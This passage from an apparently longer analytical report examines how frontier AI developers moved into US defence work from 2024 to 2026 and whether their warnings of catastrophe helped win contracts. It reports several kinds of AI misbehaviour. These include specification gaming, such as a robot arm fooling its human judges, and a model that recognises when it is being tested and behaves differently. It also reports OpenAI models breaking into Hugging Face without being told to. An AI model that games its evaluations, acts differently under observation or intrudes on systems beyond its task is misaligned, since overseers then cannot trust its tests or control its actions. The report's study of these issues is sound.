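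The criticism now applies more to some of the critics' three examples than to others. The definition of a safety case has improved since 2024. Red-teaming has several meanings, which the documents do not always distinguish. The criticism of thresholds is stronger now than when the critics made it.

### Misalignment as a reliability problem

One reply is that the two kinds of safety deal with different dangers and a country needs both. The table above supports this. The army could not learn from work on dialects whether the same model could help a stranger make a nerve agent.

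CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, goes further and argues that misalignment is itself a military reliability problem. A model is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. (The paper had funding from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation that also supports AI safety research.)

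The paper begins with failures of ordinary software. In 1991 a timing error caused a Patriot battery to miss an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran. In 2003 Patriots shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied aircrew. Such incidents encouraged investment in testing, which worked reasonably well for software whose rules engineers could trace, but a large neural network cannot be traced in the same way.

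According to CNAS, misalignment makes matters worse in three ways. Greater ability may increase the harm, because a system that has learned to look for the wrong targets will get better at finding them. Testing may miss the fault if the wrong goal happens to produce the right behaviour during the tests. The errors are also more likely to compound, because they push in the same direction.

Two experiments illustrate how this happens. In one, researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects by having people judge its attempts through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping the object. This is called specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the measure of success without doing the intended task. In the other, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the course. When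 they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still went right, because it had learned to go right instead of learning to reach the coin.

The transcription model could go wrong in the same way as the robotic arm. Its trainers might reward transcripts that read well. On clear recordings, the most readable transcript is usually the accurate one. On a noisy call, the model might invent a fluent sentence where an accurate transcript would have a gap, and a more capable model would invent a more convincing one. This explains how the second failure in the table could arise, and a hazard analyst would want to know about that failure.

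Khlaaf and Myers West object that alignment research focuses on a system's intent, often with speculation about its autonomy, rather than on hazards in a particular setting. CNAS has the better argument on this point, because Khlaaf and Myers West's own description of safety requires engineers to prevent hazardous effects "including due to the system intent itself". If a bad training goal can put a false sentence into an intelligence report, the fault tree should include it along with faulty microphones.

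Its evidence also raises problems for conventional testing. In some tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be under evaluation, compared with less than 10% for its predecessor. The model misbehaved more when Anthropic suppressed the parts of it associated with this awareness. A field trial is therefore a poor guide to wartime performance if the model can recognise that it is being tested. CNAS cautioned that the worst behaviour had so far appeared in contrived experiments, but it wrote this before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins.

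None of this shows that the developers' frameworks cover the military problem. Anthropic's framework addresses misaligned systems that might carry out sabotage and so make a global catastrophe more likely. Google DeepMind's lowest level for misalignment applies when it cannot rule out a model significantly undermining human control. A model that cleans up noisy phone calls would meet neither company's threshold. Feakins and colleagues raise the same difficulty when they ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage. CNAS wants the government to build realistic test environments and to stop relying solely on developers' claims, and Khlaaf and Myers West could support much of that.

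### Whether the new sense replaced the old

Some safety engineers have tried to combine the two senses. Habli and colleagues call work on frontier models' dangerous capabilities "significant and essential", but say that major gaps remain in connecting it with the risks of products that use those models. Their proposed safety case has four linked arguments:

- The ethical argument deals with trade-offs between safety and other values, and with who has accepted them.
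- The system argument covers the whole arrangement of software, people and procedures, including the linguist who checks the audio.
- The argument for a purpose-specific model covers its training and test data, such as whether they include the right dialects.
- The argument for a general-purpose model covers dangerous capabilities, safeguards and any tendency to hide its behaviour.

A developer's capability evaluation would fit into the last of these, but the others would still have to be made. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that the proposal lacks concrete risk thresholds and leaves too much of the decision about tolerable risk to "AI advisors". The first objection is true, but it would apply to any general template, because the people responsible for a particular use have to set the threshold. The second seems less fair, because Habli and colleagues give affected people, or representatives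 such as regulators, a part in accepting the trade-offs.

The developers present catastrophic-risk safety as an addition to their other safety work. Anthropic addresses other concerns through its usage policy and its research on social effects. Google (2026) keeps separate content policies on matters such as child safety and medical information. But these measures deal mostly with what users ask for and what models produce, and they do not replace a hazard analysis of an intelligence system.

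On this evidence, the new sense did not displace the old one across the field. Engineers still use the old one, and a few are extending it to frontier models. The first premise is right about the vocabulary of developers' frameworks, but the new sense replaces the old one only where someone accepts a frontier document as an answer to an engineering question. That mistake is easy to make because, as Feakins and colleagues point out, two prominent international documents, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, take their definition of a safety case from the frontier literature. An official who looks the term up there will find the newer usage, but still has grounds to demand a hazard analysis under MIL-STD-882E when a contract cites it.

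## From military-use bans to defence contracts, 2024 to 2025

While frontier developers were writing their policies on catastrophic risk, several of them changed their rules on military customers. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each gave up some restriction on military or intelligence work. By July 2025 the Pentagon had contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI. The co-option argument's third premise is that the developers' reputation for safety helped them win this work. The companies' own texts are not enough to establish whether this is true, but they show what each company allowed, when, and the reason it gave.

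Some of these policy changes lifted a ban on military use and others only narrowed one, though critics tend to describe them all as companies dropping their bans. A company lifts a ban when it deletes the rule and puts no specific prohibition in its place. It narrows a ban when it continues to forbid some of the uses or exempts only certain customers. The difference can determine whether an army unit may use a model to transcribe intercepted phone calls.

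### OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "activity that has high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that OpenAI had removed the second example when it rewrote the page. The new rule banned using the service "to harm yourself or others". It still prohibited developing or using weapons, injuring people, destroying property and breaking into computer systems.

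OpenAI had therefore narrowed its ban to allow armies as customers while still forbidding the use of its products for weapons. The old rule, read plainly, forbade the transcription tool because an army was using it. Under the new rule, whether the tool was allowed depended on whether transcribing a call counts as harming someone if the transcript leads to an air strike. When The Intercept asked whether the rule against harm covered all military use, an OpenAI spokesperson repeated the list of forbidden acts. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military technology, thought the new wording left OpenAI free to support military operations as long as it stayed out of weapons development "narrowly defined".

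OpenAI first said it made the January 2024 edit to produce a clearer document. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2025) still gives that reason and does not mention the military. A spokesperson later added that OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Robson (2024), in *OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools*, reported that communications surveillance was also among the uses OpenAI still prohibited.

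Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, objected to the new policy's emphasis on legality over safety because much warfare is lawful. The wording of OpenAI's *Usage policies* partly supports her objection, since it promised customers flexibility as long as they obeyed the law and did no harm. It is unclear whether the old ban had restrained anyone. In 2023 OpenAI would not say whether it would enforce the ban, and The Intercept found signs that military staff were already using ChatGPT-based tools for paperwork.

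### Exceptions at Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic kept its general rules but made exceptions to them. In June 2024, its *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced contract terms that let "carefully selected government agencies" use its Claude models for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis. The examples were combating human trafficking, identifying covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of military activity early enough for diplomats to act. The bans on designing or using weapons, disinformation campaigns, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in force. Anthropic's stated reason was that AI could help elected governments serve their citizens and promote peace and security.

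The exceptions applied only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a grade in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy for models that did not yet need its stricter safeguards. In this case, safety rules meant to address catastrophic risk therefore limited government use.

The army unit might have qualified if Anthropic had selected it, but the public might not have found out. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* reproduces a clause that lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" where it judges the safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas points out that Anthropic does not have to disclose the exceptions it grants, so it can relax its rules for an agency without changing the public policy. In October 2025, Anthropic was still considering further changes. According to the unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2025), it planned to let customers such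 as the Pentagon use Claude to conduct cyber operations with a human in the loop, where Claude had previously done only work like threat analysis. The source said that better and more reliable models across the industry had made this possible.

Meta's exception covered far more customers. Meta publishes its Llama models for anyone to download, under a policy that forbade using them for espionage or for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications", as NDTV reported. On 4 November 2024 it exempted American defence agencies and their contractors, along with similar bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The policy still formally barred other countries' armies.

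*Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) did not name any use that was still forbidden to the exempted agencies. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that it was up to the countries themselves to use AI ethically and in line with international law. One contractor, Scale AI, was already adapting Llama for "planning operations and identifying adversaries' vulnerabilities", which is much closer to fighting than any of Anthropic's examples. Clegg's main reason was that American open-source models should beat Chinese ones and become the world's standard. He also mentioned logistics, terrorist financing and cyber defence.

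### The Palantir and Anduril partnerships

Three days after Meta's announcement, Anthropic agreed to supply Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir, a data-analysis company that already worked for them. Claude 3 and 3.5 would run inside Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud service, according to TechPowerUp's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS* (2024). The arrangement was a sales channel, not a new policy, and its stated benefits were modest, such as processing complex data quickly and spotting patterns. The Washington Times (2024) reported Anthropic's head of sales, Kate Earle Jensen, making the same case, that officials could handle large amounts of data far more effectively.

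Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) noted that companies which had already mastered the government's complicated contracting requirements had an advantage. This offers one explanation of how a young company like Anthropic reached classified customers, without assuming that its views on catastrophe impressed anyone.

OpenAI's partnership with the weapons company Anduril, announced on 4 December 2024, was closer to combat. According to the press release in ASDNews' *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance US AI Leadership* (2024), the two companies would train models on Anduril's data about drone threats. The models would help soldiers to "detect, assess and respond to" attacks from the air by combining urgent information and reducing the operators' workload. The companies justified the partnership by citing the need to protect troops from drones and the race with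 China.

OpenAI did not change its usage policy for this work. Six weeks earlier, OpenAI (2024) had repeated that nobody could use its technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. Shooting down a drone destroys property, and the press release also listed crewed aircraft among the threats that American forces face, so defending against those threats could harm people. Presumably OpenAI regarded air defence as outside the ban, but the companies did not explain this. When a ban depends on this sort of interpretation, a company can narrow it without changing its wording.

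The press release also called a "shared commitment to AI safety and ethics" a cornerstone of the partnership. It promised oversight and "technically-informed protocols" but named no standard, test or failure rate. This is a clear example of the vocabulary that Khlaaf and Myers West object to.

### Google's weapons and surveillance pledge

EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) traces Google's 2018 pledge to the outcry over the company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google did not renew the contract, and it published AI principles with a section headed "AI applications we will not pursue". Bloomberg Law's *Google Removes Language on Weapons From Public AI Principles* (2025) compares that section with the later version. The pledge ruled out weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is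 to cause or directly facilitate injury", according to an archived copy quoted in Neowin's *Google no longer promises to refrain from using AI in military weaponry*. It also covered certain kinds of surveillance and technologies that undermine human rights.

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the whole section. In its new principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence in line with international law and human rights, according to Quartz. In *Responsible AI*, Google said it would assess whether the benefits of particular work "substantially outweigh potential risks". It still forbade illegal use of its services, but no longer forbade any category of weapon. This change lifted a ban more clearly than any of the others. Google's reason was that "democracies should lead in AI development" at a time of global competition.

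The same post announced the second version of the Frontier Safety Framework, which had stronger recommendations for preventing model theft and a new section on systems that might deliberately undermine human control. Google therefore tightened its rules on catastrophic risks on the same day that it dropped the rule on weapons from its principles. It did not present either change as a reason for the other. Read separately, the two documents give opposite impressions of whether the company had become more cautious.

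Privacy International's *When algorithms go to war*, a joint project with the peace organisation PAX, concludes that companies "have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines". That fairly describes what Google did, but it would be too strong for the 2024 changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, because both companies kept their bans on weapons.

### The contracts of June and July 2025

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) signed its first frontier model contract with OpenAI on 16 June 2025. On 14 July, CDAO (2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI. Each of the four contracts had a ceiling of $200 million.

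All four were "prototype other transaction agreements". Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes these as flexible but binding agreements that pay for research and prototypes without all the regulations that govern traditional contracts.

A ceiling is the most that the government may spend under an agreement, and the government does not have to reach it. The better guide to what a company will receive is the sum "obligated", which is money the government has legally committed. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) recorded $1,999,998 obligated to OpenAI at signing, and

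$1,999,998 ÷ $200,000,000 ≈ 1%.

The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) gave exactly the same figure for Anthropic, for Google and for AIQ Phase LLC, whose award matches the one CDAO announced for xAI. Together the four companies had about $8 million in commitments, while the headline ceilings added up to $800 million. The gap did not close quickly in OpenAI's case. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, a public record of the award, still showed $2.0 million obligated on 31 March 2026. An amendment had raised the potential value by one dollar. (Money under separate or classified agreements might not appear there.)

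Sources differ on the length of the contracts. The official notices gave an estimated completion date of July 2026, but Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, which matches the July 2027 end date in HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014*. Google's record gives the same end date. OpenAI's award was originally due to end in June 2026, but the Pentagon later extended it by a year.

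The official notices, OpenAI and the contracts describe the purpose of the money differently. The notices describe every company's work as "prototype frontier AI capabilities" for both "warfighting" and office work. CDAO wanted "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps with software tools. OpenAI (2025) wrote about health care for service members, purchasing data and cyber defence, and said that every use had to comply with its own policies. It did not mention warfighting. According to The Intercept, which obtained the contracts through a lawsuit, the prototypes were to "improve military advantage" or military decision-making, and all four contracts mention autonomous systems. The companies also agreed to supply risk forecasts. Later amendments added further work, and Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over one of them in 2026.

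### The reasons the companies gave

The policy changes, partnerships and contracts led to eleven main public statements, counting OpenAI's October 2024 essay on national security. Most give several reasons.

| Stated reason | Statements | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency, including faster analysis of data | 9 | OpenAI (Oct 2024, June 2025), Anthropic (June 2024, July 2025), Anthropic–Palantir, Meta, OpenAI–Anduril, Google (July 2025), xAI |
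| Democratic or American advantage over rivals | 6 | OpenAI (Oct 2024), Meta, OpenAI–Anduril, Google (Feb 2025), Anthropic (July 2025), xAI |
| Defence against cyberattack or drones | 5 | OpenAI (Jan 2024, Oct 2024, June 2025), Meta, OpenAI–Anduril |
| Catastrophic risk from AI | 0 | Anthropic comes close twice |

Two near misses could arguably count. In June 2024 Anthropic wrote that working with governments was essential for a safe transition to "transformative AI", and in July 2025 it offered to help the Pentagon anticipate hostile uses of AI. Neither statement mentions a catastrophe, but a reader who knows the company will take both to imply one. Counting both would bring the total to only two out of eleven.

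Khlaaf and Myers West attribute two justifications to the developers, the race with China and the existential threat from advanced AI. These statements support the first attribution but offer very little evidence for the second. Google's and xAI's July announcements are typical. Kelly's *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (2025) promised "innovation and efficiency", and xAI (2025) promised faster government services and help with unsolved scientific problems. Where the word "existential" does appear, in Amodei's *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), it describes the importance of using AI to defend democracies against autocratic adversaries. Biological security is prominent in OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), but that was published a year after the contracts.

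Safety appears in the record more often as a credential than as a reason. Anthropic wrote that its safety testing, work on governance and strict usage policies made Claude "uniquely suited for sensitive national security applications". CDAO praised frontier companies as a group for their pioneering work on the technology's benefits and risks. These two statements support the third premise better than any warning of catastrophe in the record. However, press releases are weak evidence of what people said in private meetings, and a reputation for safety can help a company that never mentions it.

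The xAI contract is evidence to the contrary. Mathews (2025) noted in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts* that the company had most recently been in the news because its chatbot had praised Hitler. xAI's announcement did not mention safety, yet the company received a contract with the same ceiling as Anthropic's on the same day. The comparison is imperfect because Musk had warned about the dangers of AI for years, but a good reputation for safe products was evidently not a condition of getting the contract.

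### Revenue, competition and politics

Money is the obvious alternative explanation. When OpenAI changed its policy, Palazzolo pointed out in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the narrower ban could open a "lucrative market". Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* linked the 2025 awards to a budget request seeking billions of dollars for AI and autonomous systems. Two million dollars is not much to a company that trains frontier models, so the companies must have been attracted by the contracts that might follow.

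Competition between suppliers helps explain pricing and policy changes that immediate revenue does not. In August 2025, the US government's central purchasing agency announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). Google had already cut the price of its office software for government customers by 71%. Companies set prices like these when they want customers to adopt their products before a rival's. The policy changes also came close together, with Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all announcing defence arrangements within a month. According to *Meta's military push is as much about the battle for open-source AI* (Meyer, 2024), Meta had a further motive, because government use would strengthen its position in the dispute over whether companies should release powerful models openly.

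As an explanation, a changed political climate fits Google's case best. Daily Sabah's *Google removes vows not to use AI for weapons, surveillance* noted that the company's new principles appeared weeks after its chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration. The change of president cannot explain the policy changes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which all came while Joe Biden was in office. Biden's administration also wanted frontier models. The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024) accompanied a national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, and OpenAI published an essay the same day welcoming the chance to do more national security work.

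These explanations mostly concern why the companies wanted to sell. The co-option argument also needs to explain why the Pentagon bought and on what terms, which depends less on the companies' motives. In November 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, said that most commercial offerings "aren't yet technically mature enough to comply with our ethical AI principles", as The Intercept reported. Twenty months later the department was paying four companies to build prototypes for warfighting. Either the models had matured, the department had become easier to satisfy, or both.

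## Whether warnings of catastrophe worked as advertising to governments

None of the developers gave catastrophic risk from AI as a reason for their defence work when they announced it. That doesn't settle the second and third premises, because officials also hear warnings in congressional hearings and newspapers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, keeps a record of company leaders' statements, which includes Anthropic's 2023 warning to Congress that AI could make it possible to create bioweapons within two to three years. Amodei and three other senior people at the company also signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Officials who heard these warnings may have become more willing to buy from the people who gave them.

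### How a warning could help sell a model

Suppose a developer warns that its model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations. The warning could help the developer as follows:

1. An official who hears it learns that someone could attack her country's power stations. She also learns that her own side could use the model, either to repair the flaws or to attack an enemy.
2. She assumes that rival states want the same ability, so waiting seems risky.
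3. She can't easily check the claim, since only the developer has the model. She asks the developer how serious the danger is and what to do about it.
4. The developer's answers influence what the government buys and how it tests it, although the developer is also one of the sellers.

Nobody has to plan this. It is a bit like warning a racing driver that a car is dangerously fast.

Part of Khlaaf and Myers West's argument helps explain the third step. A state can demonstrate a nuclear weapon by exploding one, but outsiders struggle to verify claims about software, so they fall back on general benchmarks and impressions. An alarming statement from the model's developers could shape those impressions.

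The process by which a warning leads to a sale can fail at any point. The official may not believe the warning, or may respond by restricting the model. She may also want the model for an unrelated reason, such as its ability to summarise documents. This is a serious possibility for the 2025 contracts, which covered a lot of ordinary office work.

### Danger and advantage in the same texts

Two weeks before President Trump returned to office, the Wall Street Journal published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage*, by Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) wrote that by 2027 AI would probably be able to complete tasks that take people months or years, "such as designing new weapons or curing diseases". When Anthropic spoke to Congress, it described AI's help with weapons as a danger, but in the article weapons design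 is one of the things AI will be able to do for whichever country leads. Amodei and Pottinger add that leadership could "extend American military pre-eminence". They ask the new administration to assess how adversaries might use AI against Americans and to deploy AI for national defence.

This is about as close as a developer's public writing comes to the proposed mechanism. Still, most of the article is about keeping advanced chips out of China, and it doesn't recommend buying from anyone in particular.

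Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) made the connection more systematically two months later in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks leads the non-profit Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the defence contractor Scale AI. They compare AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology and warn about rival states, terrorists and systems that escape human control. They also call AI-enabled weapons increasingly essential for military strength. They argue against a moratorium by saying that states would not agree to stop when tests find a dangerous ability, because "militaries desire precisely these hazardous capabilities". The same reasoning explains why a general might read a developer's report on dangerous capabilities as advertising.

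The same paper is poor evidence that people who warn about catastrophe want lower standards. It rejects both a hands-off policy and a single government-led project to build superintelligence. The physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and the paper argues for keeping the tolerated risk of losing control of AI near that figure. It warns that competition could push officials to accept a risk above 10%. Khlaaf and Myers West cite a shorter essay by Hendrycks and Schmidt as an example of arms-race reasoning and complain that frontier safety frameworks lack numerical thresholds. The paper does propose a numerical threshold for loss of control, but that threshold would not help anyone decide how many mistaken air strikes to tolerate.

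Developers also advised the White House directly. In March 2025, while the White House was collecting ideas for a national AI plan, Anthropic (2025) told it that more and more AI systems would have significant national security implications. When the plan came out in July, Anthropic wrote that many of its recommendations reflected the company's submission. A company is likely to overestimate its own influence, and the White House had asked others for comments too. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that OpenAI, in its response, warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030".

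Gilad Abiri, a law professor, argues that companies and officials use this kind of language to avoid regulation, but he also cites bioweapons and loss of control as reasons to regulate. The co-option argument usually treats warnings about China and warnings about catastrophe together. They can work against each other, because fear of China gives a government a reason to hurry, while fear of catastrophe gives it a reason to step in.

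### The risk-forecasting and information-sharing clauses

The best documentary evidence comes from the contracts, which The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit and described in September 2026. The Pentagon praised the "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" of frontier laboratories and credited them with "a clear vision of the next wave" of developments. It wanted them to explain the risks of coming models so that it could "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce those risks. The scheduled work also included "threat ideation exercises", which presumably means thinking up ways someone could use the technology to do harm.

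All four agreements also had an information-sharing clause, which worked in both directions:

| What the companies would give the Pentagon | What the Pentagon could give the companies |
|---|---|
| Feedback on its strategies for adopting frontier AI | Its plans and strategies for adopting AI |
| Briefings on how models perform and how people may use them | Briefings on military missions and threats |
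| Projections of how frontier AI will develop | Benchmark datasets for military uses |

Staff from all four companies would join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, which simulate real situations. Google would also lead seminars on "responsible AI" and brief officials on how America's adversaries use AI.

These clauses are better evidence than a press release that the developers were treated as experts on risk, because they describe work the companies had to do. They also support the claim, in the third premise, that developers gained a say in evaluation. A company that sees the Pentagon's benchmark datasets can tell the Pentagon which tests are badly designed, but it can also train its model to do well on the tests.

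The Pentagon's wording is weaker evidence that warnings of catastrophe produced the companies' standing. It paired their skill at forecasting risk with their knowledge of what was coming next, which they would have had even if they had never warned anyone. A navy that buys engines also asks the manufacturer how they might fail. The wording is the same for all four companies, so it looks like a standard description of the industry rather than a judgement on each company's record.

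The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that many of the documents are heavily redacted and that the Pentagon later said it had released a draft of one OpenAI amendment by mistake. That dispute is about how often the model should refuse requests. One mistakenly released draft could not account for language that appears in contracts with four companies.

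Khlaaf told The Intercept that the laboratories' risk forecasts so far had been light on evidence and had emphasised risks that benefit the companies, such as the arms race. She was presumably judging their published forecasts. Her paper adopts Starr's division of labour, under which technical experts should estimate risk. Her objection is stronger against the clause on strategy, because a supplier that advises a customer on how fast to adopt its products is doing more than estimating risk.

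### The comparison with xAI

xAI's award matched Anthropic's, and its contract contained the same praise for the laboratories' risk forecasting. If the companies had won their contracts through their reputations for safety, xAI should have done worse than Anthropic. Dawn reported that xAI launched a range of products called "Grok for Government" on the day of the awards.

There is plenty of evidence that xAI's reputation was weaker. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Reason that the company had released "startlingly little documentation" on the values it gives its models. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, xAI received a failing grade and fell from fourth place to seventh. (That ranking came a year after the award, so it could not have influenced the Pentagon. The scandal over its chatbot's praise of Hitler came just before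 the award.)

The equal treatment of xAI counts against the simplest version of the third premise, in which each company relies on its own reputation. It is much weaker evidence against a version in which warnings raised the standing of the whole industry. The Pentagon credited "frontier AI labs" in general, and xAI could have benefited from warnings that Anthropic and OpenAI had issued.

Musk's warnings extended to weapons. He had been among those arguing against making "new tools for killing people", according to a Bloomberg report carried by ArcaMax, which also described SpaceX and xAI competing in a Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. The comparison therefore suggests that the contract didn't depend on the company's safety record, but it doesn't rule out that Musk's warnings played a part.

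Palantir and Anduril would make a better comparison, since neither became known for warning about human extinction. If the Pentagon also described them as expert forecasters of risk, it may just use that phrase when writing to AI companies. If it never did, the developers' warnings become a more plausible explanation for the phrase, but so does the fact that they build the models.

A reputation for safety may even have done some harm. *The AI Arms Race* (2026), a hostile opinion piece in RealClearPolicy, quotes an unnamed former Trump official who calls Anthropic a "safe haven for Biden officials" who were trying to get into national security work. The complaint is more about party politics than safety, but someone who held that view is unlikely to have found the company's warnings reassuring.

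### A model too dangerous to release

A more direct test came in April 2026, when Anthropic said that its new model, Mythos Preview, was too good at breaking into computer systems for general release. It gave access only to selected organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, along with $100 million in usage credits, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*. Altman was a competitor, and his own company did something similar in September. It said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead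 of IPOs* (2026).

By mid-April the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos, two sources told Axios. The Pentagon had already moved to cut Anthropic off after a dispute over contract terms. Reuters could not immediately verify the report (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). If it is right, the NSA wanted the model for the same ability that had led Anthropic to restrict it, and wanted it enough to work around its department leaders' dispute with the company.

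That fits the first step of the mechanism well, but it is unclear how much the warning contributed. Axios did not know what the NSA was doing with Mythos, but other organisations mostly used it to look for weaknesses in their own systems. The NSA's code-breakers can also test a model themselves instead of relying on the warning. The warning may have served as a fairly innocent kind of advertising, by drawing the agency's attention to a product that then did what Anthropic said it would.

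The government's alarm also cost the developers sales, which is evidence against the idea that their warnings worked as advertising. *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht, describes how the administration stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access to Mythos and told OpenAI to delay a release. The administration also imposed export controls on another Anthropic model, Fable 5, which took it off the market for a time.

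### Warnings that came true

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. OpenAI later admitted it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The break-in confirmed that models could attack real networks and a developer could lose control of its own test. It also gave officials the kind of tangible demonstration Khlaaf and Myers West had said software could not provide.

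Cryptography followed a similar course. That same month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on two algorithms, one of them a weakened version of a widely used cipher, but neither affected any system in use. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported them to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

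Khlaaf and Myers West's word "speculative" no longer fits the warnings about hacking. A break-in at a software company can't confirm the separate warnings about bioweapons and extinction, but a forecaster who was right about hacking deserves a more careful hearing on those.

A true warning can still work as an advertisement. If a locksmith truthfully tells the police that his new tool opens any safe, they may buy the tool and hire him as an adviser because of it. Whether the warning helped him depends on what the police would have done without it. The truth of the warning is relevant to a separate question, whether the police were wise to listen.

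The Hugging Face break-in vindicates the warning but damages the credibility of the people who gave it, because a company that failed to contain its own agents is a doubtful choice to advise others on containing theirs. Khlaaf made this criticism in The Intercept, though she can't easily reconcile it with the view that the danger was science fiction.

The incidents of 2026 cannot have caused contracts that the Pentagon signed in 2025. At most they show how governments respond once a danger is clear, and by then the companies were no longer the only ones giving warnings. In June, the intelligence agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems could be months away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Two months later, OpenAI,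 Anthropic and more than 100 other companies published a letter with a similar warning, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The agencies may have learned a lot from the companies' models, but they had their own experts to assess it.

The December announcement was an odd advertisement because the companies were trying to calm people down. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), they and the administration coordinated their messages after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled the markets. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, but added that "American labs are not the only research labs", a short version of the argument about rivals. A conscientious researcher would also tell the government first about flaws this serious, so the companies' decision to do so reveals little about their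 motives. Telling the government first did, however, give them a part in deciding what the public would learn, a closer advisory role than any described in the published clauses of the 2025 contracts.

### Critics who believe the warnings

Some of the harshest criticism comes from people who think the danger is real. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and others signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signatories included Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about extinction, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. They accused the company of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*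 (2026) called the attempt to build such AI reckless.

Khlaaf and Myers West would agree with the signatories that a reputation for safety can give a company unearned power, but they disagree about why that is bad. The Center for AI Safety thinks the warnings are true and Anthropic is ignoring them, while Khlaaf and Myers West think the warnings distract from faults that engineers could test for now. The signatories don't name governments among the audiences that Anthropic courted, although they do accuse it of lobbying for self-serving regulation. Their statement is therefore better evidence of safety branding in general than of a sales pitch to the Pentagon.

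Chief executives of frontier companies also called for a slowdown in development in September 2026, around the time that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A company that only wanted to sell more would not normally ask for this. But a company gives up little by calling for a slowdown until somebody actually slows down. Two months later, Anthropic's share sale raised a record sum of more than $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

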